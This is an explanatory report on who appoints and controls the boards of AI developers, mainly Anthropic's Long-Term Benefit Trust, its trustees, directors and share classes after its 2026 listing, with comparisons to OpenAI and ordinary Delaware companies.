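# Who appoints the boards of AI companies, and what those boards decide

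## How company boards are appointed, and what changes when the power is divided

A company's board of directors has final legal authority over the business, and it hires and can dismiss the chief executive. At most companies the shareholders elect the directors, but two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) work differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors, and an entity that belongs to the seven co-founders has just over half of the votes for the rest. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the whole board of the business.

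Anthropic's founders wanted a legal design that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic closed its first public sale of shares, selling 1.127 billion at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The design now also affects members of the public who invested, because they own part of the company but do not choose most of its board.

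### The ordinary board

At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. The directors choose the chief executive and other officers, who run the company from day to day. Shareholders who dislike the result can vote the directors out.

A company's board runs it, not its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* the board manages the company or directs those who do. The same principle applies well beyond Delaware. Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, traces it to section 8.01 of the Revised Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state company law. A shareholder with 90% of the votes can replace every director but cannot sign a contract for the company or tell an engineer to stop work.

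Directors can act only as a group. Under the Delaware Code, a board meeting needs a quorum, which is a majority of all the directors, and a motion needs a majority of those present to pass. A company can raise either threshold in its charter, the public document that creates its shares and sets who elects which directors, or in its bylaws, its internal rules. Directors can also act without a meeting, but normally only if all of them consent in writing, so a single dissenter can force a discussion.

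Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. The main exception is the staggered board, where directors are divided into groups, usually three, and only one group is up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. On a seven-seat board with groups of two, two and three, even a shareholder with most of the votes would need two annual meetings to win control. Staggered boards were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but large US companies have mostly given them up this century, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

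### Four tools that alter the pattern

Companies mostly divide the power to appoint directors by issuing several classes of share. A company's charter can give any class the right to elect one or more directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) gives a typical example from before Anthropic went public, when investors with preferred shares elected one director of their own.

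A company's charter can give the right to elect most of its directors to someone who gains nothing when the company's value rises. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, the Class T stock that elects most of the board has no economic rights.

A nonprofit parent normally has no shareholders of its own. Its directors answer to its members if it has any, and otherwise they usually choose their own successors. If the nonprofit holds the shares that elect a company's board, the nonprofit's directors elect that board, as shareholders do elsewhere, and the company's investors cannot vote the nonprofit's directors out. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business. The parent and the company are separate legal entities with separate boards, even when the same people sit on both.

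A purpose trust can achieve a similar result. In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most trusts have beneficiaries, particular people who can take the trustees to court, but a purpose trust exists for a stated aim instead. If the property is a share that elects directors, the trustees must cast that vote to serve the aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust, and according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement insulates its trustees from any financial interest in the company. The weakness of a purpose trust is that it has no beneficiaries, who would have the best reason to sue a careless trustee.

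The public benefit corporation (PBC) leaves the election of directors alone and changes what they must weigh once elected. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI Group have this form. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances

- the financial interests of the shareholders,
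- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and
- the public benefit that the charter names.

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have less discretion than those of a public benefit corporation (PBC). They may consider workers, customers or the public only so far as this helps the shareholders financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The difference is sharpest when a company is up for sale. Since a 1986 ruling known as *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary company have had to seek the highest price they can reasonably get. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman,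 Greecher and colleagues at Wilson Sonsini, reports that on 29 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, ruled for the first time on what PBC directors owe. (The law firm also worked on Anthropic's listing.) Cook held that PBC directors need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* identifies the case as *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), Cook reasoned that a duty to maximise price cannot coexist with a statutory duty to balance these interests.

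A PBC board may turn down a higher bid and, by the same logic, hold back a profitable model, but it is much less clear that it ever has to. Under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, a director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Nearly any considered decision passes that test, including a decision to release the model. Members of the public harmed by the decision have no claim against the director under this duty, and only shareholders above a certain size can sue to enforce it. The choice of directors matters so much at these companies because the duty does very little to make a board cautious, even though it protects a cautious board from its shareholders.

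### Whom a director serves

A director has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the benefit of the company and its shareholders as a whole, not for whoever appointed the director. Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code takes the same approach to public benefit corporations (PBCs). It refers to duties "to stockholders and the corporation" and has no separate rule for a director elected by one class of shares.

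The standard illustration is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and had placed its own people on UOP's board. Two of them used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. They concluded that buying the rest of UOP would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. Signal then offered $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The court held that the two men owed UOP undivided loyalty while they sat on its board, regardless of who else employed them.

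This limits what an appointer can command. Delaware judges have said many times that the power to manage belongs to the board (one opinion on the Delaware Courts website opens with a string of such precedents). An appointer may argue with its directors and choose people who already share its views, but it cannot lawfully order them to vote a certain way. A director who obeyed such an order against their own judgement of the company's interests would breach the duty. The same limit applies to decisions about executives. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, Anthropic's prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The Trust can only change the directors, who then decide for themselves whether to do so.

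An appointer that wants to direct a board as well as choose its members must get that power in writing. Delaware law lets a charter give particular board powers to someone else, and since 2024 it has also let a company promise a shareholder, by contract, not to take certain steps without that shareholder's consent.

### A board of seven

Suppose an AI company has seven directors. Body A, which cares mostly about safety, appoints four of them. Body B, which represents the investors, appoints the other three, one of whom is the chief executive. The company has finished a new model, and the board is voting on a motion to release it. All of A's directors think the model is too dangerous, and all of B's directors want to release it.

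If everyone attends, the motion fails with three votes for and four against, and the model is not released. A prevails by a single vote. But A cannot order its four directors how to vote, so if just one of them finds the safety case unconvincing, the motion passes four to three.

Now suppose one of A's seats is vacant. Six directors attend, which is more than the quorum of four, and they split three to three. A motion needs a majority of those present, so a tie defeats it, and the result depends on what the motion proposes. If it proposes releasing the model, the model is again held back. But at many companies officers decide on product releases under authority that the board gave them earlier. In that case the chief executive can schedule the release, and A's directors have to propose a motion to stop it. That motion also fails three to three, and the model is released. A would win either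 vote with a full board, but with the vacancy, the winner is whichever side prefers what happens if the board does nothing. In a company with an active chief executive, that will often be the chief executive's side.

If the chief executive breaks ties, B gets the release it wants. The six directors split three to three, the chief executive's extra vote makes it four to three, and the company releases the model. Delaware law permits this rule, since a charter can give one director more votes than another. The rule matters only when a director is missing or abstains, because seven votes cannot tie. In that case, A has a majority of seats but a minority of votes. A's directors can also replace the chief executive over the release if all four vote for it, but not if only three do, since a tied motion fails even before anyone uses a casting vote.

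A's remedy is to fill the vacant seat, so the speed of appointment affects safety. Until then, A's three directors can stay away from meetings. The three remaining directors are one short of a quorum, so the board cannot act. This blocks a motion to release, but it does not stop officers who already have the authority to release.

Anthropic's own board looked much like this shortly before the listing. In the charter in force in early October 2026, loops found seven seats, four of them for the Trust and one of those four vacant, along with a rule that the chief executive breaks ties. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, held one of the other three seats. Had the directors split according to who elected them, he would have had the deciding vote. (loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing.)

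### Five powers

The right to fill board seats was only one factor in those votes. Five powers should be considered separately, because different people can hold them and a body with a lot of one power may have none of another.

Those who appoint a board choose who will make its decisions. Their influence works slowly and in advance, since they have to guess how a person will judge questions that have not yet come up.

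An appointer that can also remove directors keeps some influence over the board after appointing them. Suppose all seven directors in the example favour releasing the model and A objects. If A can remove its directors at will, it can replace all four and look for people who see the danger, although the new directors will owe their loyalty to the company, as the old ones did. If A can only appoint, it must wait for terms to end, and by then the model will have been on sale for a year or two.

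Access to information is easy to overlook, but overseeing a company is hard without it. Directors depend heavily on the officers they supervise, and the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and experts report to them. A body outside the boardroom may know much less, because it receives only what the law, the charter or a contract entitles it to. A PBC must give its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least once every two years, with facts and an assessment of its success. That statement may help an appointer judge a director's record, but it will be of little help to anyone who wants to stop a release next week.

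A veto lets its holder block a decision but not make one. The law gives shareholders something like a veto over mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets and its dissolution. A charter can create other vetoes by raising the number of votes a decision needs. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, as loops describes them, certain matters in an unpublished agreement needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director the preferred shareholders elected. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so a bloc of four, enough to win any ordinary vote, would have needed one more director on those matters.

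The power to change the rules can undo all the others. If the charter fixes the number of directors at seven, for example, only a charter amendment can change it, which normally takes a vote of the board and then one of the shareholders. If the bylaws set the number, whoever controls the bylaws can change it. If they add two seats for B, A's majority of four to three becomes a minority of four to five, even though no director has lost a seat. A company can also give up its PBC status. Delaware required a supermajority of shareholders to approve this until 2020, when it dropped the requirement, according to Cooley.

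At Anthropic, this last power is the least settled part of the arrangement. As loops read the charter in force before the listing, the Trust's stock could be converted into common shares only with the Trust's consent, and loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement included some way to dissolve the Trust. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the later prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust keeps its majority of seats only as long as those two groups allow it.

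The table shows who holds each power. "Founder LLC" is the co-founders' entity at Anthropic. It has 50.1% of the "general vote", which is the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

| Power | Ordinary board | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To appoint directors | Shareholders | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | The Trust, for a majority of seats; the general vote, for the rest |
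| To remove directors | Shareholders | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust, for the directors it elects; the general vote, for the rest |
| To be informed | Directors, through the officers; shareholders, through periodic reports | Directors of OpenAI Group; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, on safety and security | Directors, through the officers; the trustees do not sit on the board |
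| To veto | Shareholders, on mergers and other matters that the law reserves to them | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, on releases it considers unsafe | Founder LLC, on anything that needs a majority in the general vote |
| To change the rules | Board and shareholders together | The board that the Foundation appoints, together with shareholders | Board and shareholders together; founders and employees can jointly overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |

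## Anthropic's trust and how it elects directors

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect some of Anthropic's directors. The investment documents for the company's Series A, its first round of outside funding, provided for the committee in 2021. It was not due to elect anyone until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic sought members and had outside lawyers check the legal design for weaknesses. By 2023 the committee had become a trust.

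When its Series C round closed that year, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold. It also added a board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill. The Series C investors thus gained a say in choosing the board while accepting that the Trust would eventually elect most of the directors.

The Trust gained its seats on Anthropic's board in steps. John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, who helped design the arrangement, described the schedule in a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The board then had five seats. The Trust would elect one director, then two, then three, with each step coming either after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount of money. The charter set the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board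 determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and four of them were the Trust's.

Anthropic said it started slowly to leave itself room to correct an untried structure. It also thought that a company works best with few parties to satisfy while it is young, and needs more checks as it matures and affects more people outside it.

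### The Trust as a legal body

The Trust has five voting trustees and an administrative trustee. The administrative trustee is a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, and its presence keeps the Trust under Delaware's law and courts. Everyone who writes about "the trustees", including the Trust's designers, means the five voting trustees. The Trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic strikes the balance its charter requires.

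A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, the agreement would leave it to the company and its investors to sue them.

In 2023, the Class T stock consisted of a few shares with a very small financial claim. In the 2026 prospectus, it has no economic rights. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it is now a single share that the trustees vote as a unit and cannot sell.

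### Choosing and paying the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. They make the choice themselves, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

Trustees serve one-year terms and can re-elect one another. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, has served since 2023. The designers chose short terms so that trustees would have to judge one another often. Short terms also make it easy for a majority of trustees to drop a dissenter within a year, without giving a reason.

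Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Shah receives a fixed annual fee as trustee and chair, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so his pay does not depend on the share price. The ban does not stop trustees from later working for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

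That ban does not apply to the directors the Trust elects. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, each non-employee director will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, starting with the 2027 annual meeting. About three-quarters of their basic pay will be in stock.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and one of the Trust's directors, also invested his own money. A company he owns with his wife bought Anthropic preferred shares for just under $10 million, according to Financial Express's report on the prospectus. These appear to have become 169,770 ordinary shares, worth about $14.1 million at the offering price of $83. Unlike the trustees, the directors who vote on Anthropic's decisions are not insulated from the share price. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Trust listed payment in stock among the pressures on directors to favour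 stockholders.

### What the trustees know, and when

Under the 2023 terms, the trustees get advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They do not receive the board's papers as directors do, but they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the Trust.

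These rights are quite broad, but a trustee needs to know what to ask for. Suppose a new model does badly in a security test and the company plans to release it a month later. Unless the release counts as an action that requires notice, the trustees may hear nothing. If they do hear about the test, they can request the results, and neither of those two reasons for refusal seems to cover the company's tests of its own model. They can then advise the directors and executives, which is part of the Trust's job. Their only other option is to change the directors, which is slow.

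### Electing and removing a director

The trustees elect a director by agreeing on a candidate and voting the Class T share for that person, and they remove directors the same way. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the designers' article states how many trustees must agree. An even number of trustees, such as four, could tie and leave a seat empty.

According to HeadTopics' summary of the prospectus, the Trust also has more control over some board seats than others. It elects three directors on its own. The other stockholders elect three more, and Founder LLC has most of the votes for those. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its summary is imprecise in places (it gives the founders 51% of the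 vote, not 50.1%). But its claim that the Trust's control varies by seat is consistent with the qualified wording on the cover of the prospectus, where Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors.

If HeadTopics is right, the Trust can fill three of the seven board seats on its own but needs the founders' cooperation to fill the fourth, which gives it a majority. The nominating committee must approve that fourth director. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on this committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust elects most of the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

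### Trustees and directors up to October 2026

Nine people have served as trustees. Two of the first five left early: Jason Matheny to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research institute he led, and Paul Christiano to take a post at the US AI Safety Institute. When Anthropic announced both departures, it wrote that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course", as quoted in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson stayed until their terms ended in January 2026, when Cuéllar joined. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science who also advises the US government on defence technology.

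| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action (global poverty charity) | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US (charity) | 2023 | January 2026 |
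| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | In office |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | In office |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair, US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | In office |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | October 2026 | In office |

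Going by these dates, the Trust has had an empty post almost continuously since December 2023. Bernanke became the fourth trustee in July 2026, and Anthropic still planned to appoint a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Cuéllar's departure in August left three trustees and two empty posts. Stubbs filled one of them, and the one still empty is Cuéllar's, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

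The same post was very probably still vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Anthropic first filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, five days after Kahn's article, and according to Financial Express, the amended version in November still described having five trustees as an intention. It matters little whose post it was, since the trustees all have the same powers under the terms the designers described. The Trust was one trustee short, which left an even number of people voting.

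The Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, on 29 May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Reed Hastings joined the board a year later, and Anthropic says the Trust chose both directors.

| Director | Background | Joined | Elected by the Trust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive, Confluent (data software) | May 2024 | Yes; left in May 2026 |
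| Reed Hastings | Co-founder, Netflix | May 2025 | Yes |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official in the first Trump administration | February 2026 | Probably |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive, Novartis | April 2026 | Yes |

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it wrote only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, and did not make clear which of them had chosen him. The number of directors appointed by the Trust suggests that it chose him. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that these directors now formed a majority. The board had seven members, so a majority required at least four, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan make only three. Liddell is the obvious fourth, unless Anthropic was counting a director who already sat on the board, such as Daniela Amodei.

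The Trust's majority ended on 22 May 2026, when Kreps stepped down less than two months after Narasimhan joined. That left six directors, three of them elected by the Trust. The vacancy that loops found in early October was evidently his, and The Standard's account of the 26 October prospectus gives the board posts of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but mentions no successor to Kreps. His seat was probably still empty when the shares began trading in November, almost six months after he left.

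If so, new shareholders bought into a company where the Trust had the right to a board majority but did not have one among the serving directors. Anthropic's wording on the prospectus cover allows for this, because the Class T directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board, which refers to seats whether or not they are filled. If the chief executive kept his casting vote after the listing, the founders' side could still win any vote that split the board evenly.

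The empty seat may also be the one that needs the nominating committee's consent. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan hold the three seats that the Trust fills on its own, only the seventh seat is left, and the trustees could not have restored their majority without the committee's consent.

### The designers' case

Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, and their article presents the case for it from that position. They start from the founders' belief that AI may soon be immensely powerful, while the companies developing it have yet to be "limited from the outside" by the kind of laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies. Until they are, the companies have to restrain themselves. The founders also believe that Anthropic "can only be a leader on safety if it is also a leader" in developing and selling the technology. That takes a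 great deal of capital, so any restraint had to be one that investors would accept.

Anthropic gave an economic argument for the Trust when announcing it. A company's customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with it, so the prices and terms they agree reflect at least some of the harm its conduct does them. The general public has no contract with the company and cannot bargain. For most businesses the harm to the public is modest, but Anthropic thought that AI could harm outsiders on an unprecedented scale, including by threatening national security and humanity as a whole. Ordinary corporate law does little about this because directors answer only to stockholders, even in a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Trust is meant to address this by acting as "a different kind of stockholder", one that can elect and remove directors but does not profit when the share price rises.

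Anthropic expected the Trust to influence rarer decisions, not interfere in everyday business. It gave the example of whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check a future model carefully for catastrophic risks when they could be first to market instead.

The designers presented the rest of the structure, including the duty to consult and the limits on information, as a compromise between independence and "a close working relationship between the company and the Trust". They called the whole structure "a kind of modest experiment". A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without its consent (see the next section).

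Two months after Anthropic announced the Trust, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then had to take him back. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he said it could not. That answer was safe in 2023, when the Trust had not elected any directors. It is less safe once the Trust has filled all four of its seats, because those directors would have the votes to dismiss the chief executive.

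### Objections, and Anthropic's answers

Critics object that the trustees choose their own successors, so no outsider can vote them out. The Trust's designers reply that hospitals and other nonprofits that charge for their services choose directors in much the same way, and that one-year terms and the duty to consult keep the trustees from drifting from the Trust's purpose. But those checks come only from fellow trustees and from Anthropic, the company the Trust is supposed to check. Anthropic picked the first five trustees and has a say, but no vote, on every later one. Cuéllar's move makes the problem more concrete, because a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and a ban on owning shares does not remove that reason. The move does not show that he went easy on the company during his months as a trustee.

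A report questioning the independence of Anthropic's "AI safety watchdog" is about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, not the Trust. Protos linked to the report in its coverage of the listing, and a reader could easily take "watchdog" to mean the trustees. Kevin Bass published the report in September 2026 as a long social media post that drew nearly five million views. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. Bass claims that this stake helps to fund philanthropic organisations that support METR, and concludes that METR has a reason to review Anthropic kindly.

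According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the stake could be as large as 0.8% of the company, worth more than $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR says in its policy that it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company, although AI developers give it free use of their models for testing. Protos did not check the allegations, and its article includes no answer from Anthropic. The funding links do not show that METR softened any finding, though they may well deserve scrutiny. Protos' account of the report does not mention the Trust or any trustee.

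A more serious complaint about the Trust itself has been its secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* counted only three public sources on how the Trust worked. It mainly argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, that nobody outside knew how large a majority they needed, and that Anthropic "has not publicly demonstrated" that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had already explained that it wanted the override as a way to fix the experiment if it went wrong, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. But it had not published the numbers, so outsiders could not tell whether the override was a safeguard against failure or an easy way for stockholders to disable the Trust. Anthropic later began to list its directors and trustees on a main page of its website, which the post welcomed. The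 prospectus of October 2026 disclosed much more, in a chapter on the governance structure and in risk factors about it. By then the Trust was three years old, and securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose such things anyway.

The phase-in looks slower in practice than it did on paper. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it did so in April 2026, a year early. But the charter's funding milestone could have allowed a majority much sooner. TIME reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year alone. If the board had recorded the $6 billion milestone at about that time, the Trust would have gained the right to elect three of the five directors in early 2025. It had elected one by then, and it did not have a majority for another year or more. The board may have recorded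 the milestone later, or the trustees may have taken longer in order to find good candidates. Anthropic's reasons for starting slowly explain the charter's schedule, but not why the Trust would leave seats unfilled once it had the right to them, if that is what happened.

Mowshowitz has a different criticism, about the trustees' backgrounds. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, and he writes that it still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports his view. Christiano, who left in April 2024, was the only trustee who had founded an organisation for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The four trustees in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Yet the prospectus puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise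 trustees are supposed to have.

Anthropic has not answered Mowshowitz directly, but its announcements of new trustees suggest a reply. When Cuéllar joined, the company said that the Trust's membership reflects the range of areas AI will affect, including health, international security, democratic government and markets. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said that his judgement would help the company anticipate the effects of advanced AI on workers and economies. This reasoning has some merit, because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be better at that than researchers.

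The directors, however, have backgrounds similar to the trustees'. The Trust has chosen people from software, entertainment and pharmaceuticals, and from government if it chose Liddell. None of them made a career in AI safety. Yet at the time of the October prospectus, Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan knows a good deal about drug safety, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, but a regulator had to agree before any of those medicines went on sale.

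## How Anthropic's founders, employees and shareholders vote beside the trust

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the November 2026 listing changed who elects the other three. In early October, according to loops, common shareholders elected two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Under the new charter, all three are elected in a single general vote, of which Founder LLC has 50.1%. The founders therefore gained control of a seat that outside investors used to fill. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust kept its four seats, which it has had the right to fill since February.

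The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a deal lawyer, compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's registration statement. In the first draft, the founders had no special share and the Trust held control. Anthropic added the founders' share in a later draft. The lawyer approves of the timing because buyers at the listing could see the arrangement on the prospectus cover before they paid. Cloudflare's founders tried to add similar control seven years late and are now defending it in a Delaware court.

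### Five classes of share

The charter separates the right to share in profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Founder LLC (a single share) |
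| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google |
| T | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no general vote | None | The Trust (a single share) |

Because of Class N, two of the largest outside investors have almost no formal say. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, not counting the extra shares the underwriters could buy. Google and six other technology companies also bought about $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public one.

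These shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so such a buyer of Amazon's shares will get votes that Amazon did not have. The founders lose no voting power when this happens, because the Class F share's votes increase to match.

### What 50.1% decides

Anthropic defines the founders' votes as a percentage of the total. If the Class A shares have V votes between them, the Class F share has x votes, where

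x / (x + V) = 0.501, so x = (0.501 / 0.499) × V, or about 1.004V.

If Class A shares carried 10 billion votes in total, the founders' single share would carry about 10.04 billion, enough for the founders to win even if every Class A holder voted against them.

The founders' margin will usually be wider than that, because the 50.1% is a share of all existing votes and some Class A holders won't vote. If holders cast only 70% of the Class A votes, the Class F share supplies about 59% of the votes cast.

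The founders' economic stake is much smaller. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders on 30 September 2026, including some stock options, or about 1.7 billion altogether. The company's valuation in the preliminary price range implies about 18 billion shares in total. On those figures, the founders own roughly 9% of Anthropic, and any four of them own about 5%.

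The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote in the LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four people can therefore control the general vote. The other three may vote their own Class A shares the other way, but they cannot change the result. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

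If the founders deadlock, ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. According to The Legal 500, the Class F share then votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders. For example, if one founder abstains, the other six split three to three, and Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

The general vote also covers shareholder proposals and matters on which Delaware law requires a shareholder vote, such as mergers. The founders can block a merger that the whole board supports, but they cannot force one through, because the board has to approve it first.

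The general vote does not give the founders control of the board. But if the Trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he would remain a director, because the general vote fills his seat and the founders could keep re-electing him.

### Controlled-company status and the Trust's fourth seat

Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave nominations and executive pay to independent directors. It excuses a controlled company, one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

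Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies for the exemption. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, attribute this to the Trust's right to elect most of the board. The Legal 500 connects it to the Class F share, which Anthropic arranged to issue just before the offering so that the exemption would apply from listing. The Trust explanation is more convincing because the Trust fills four seats, while the founders' vote decides only three. The difference matters because an exemption that rests on the Trust can outlast the founders.

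The exemption allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating committee, so a trust with no financial stake in the company has made it possible for a founder and executive to help choose directors. Her role matters more if, as HeadTopics reports, the committee must also approve one of the Trust's own directors. Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus (Form 424B4, filed after the price is set), also reports an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's four seats.

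If the committee turned down the trustees' candidate, a Trust majority on the board could probably change the committee's membership, because boards ordinarily appoint their own committees. But the Trust has no majority until its fourth director joins. Until then, a three-to-three vote to change the committee would fail, and the Trust would still need the existing committee to approve its candidate.

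The committee's members owe Anthropic the same duties as any other director, so they could not lawfully turn down every candidate just to keep the Trust short of a vote. But they would have wide discretion over any particular candidate, and a court would find it hard to tell a pretext from an honest doubt about someone's experience.

### Can anyone overrule the Trust?

The founders cannot reverse a board decision through the general vote. If the Trust's four directors vote to hold back a model, Founder LLC has no vote on the matter. It could replace the three directors elected by the general vote, but the Trust's four directors could still outvote them.

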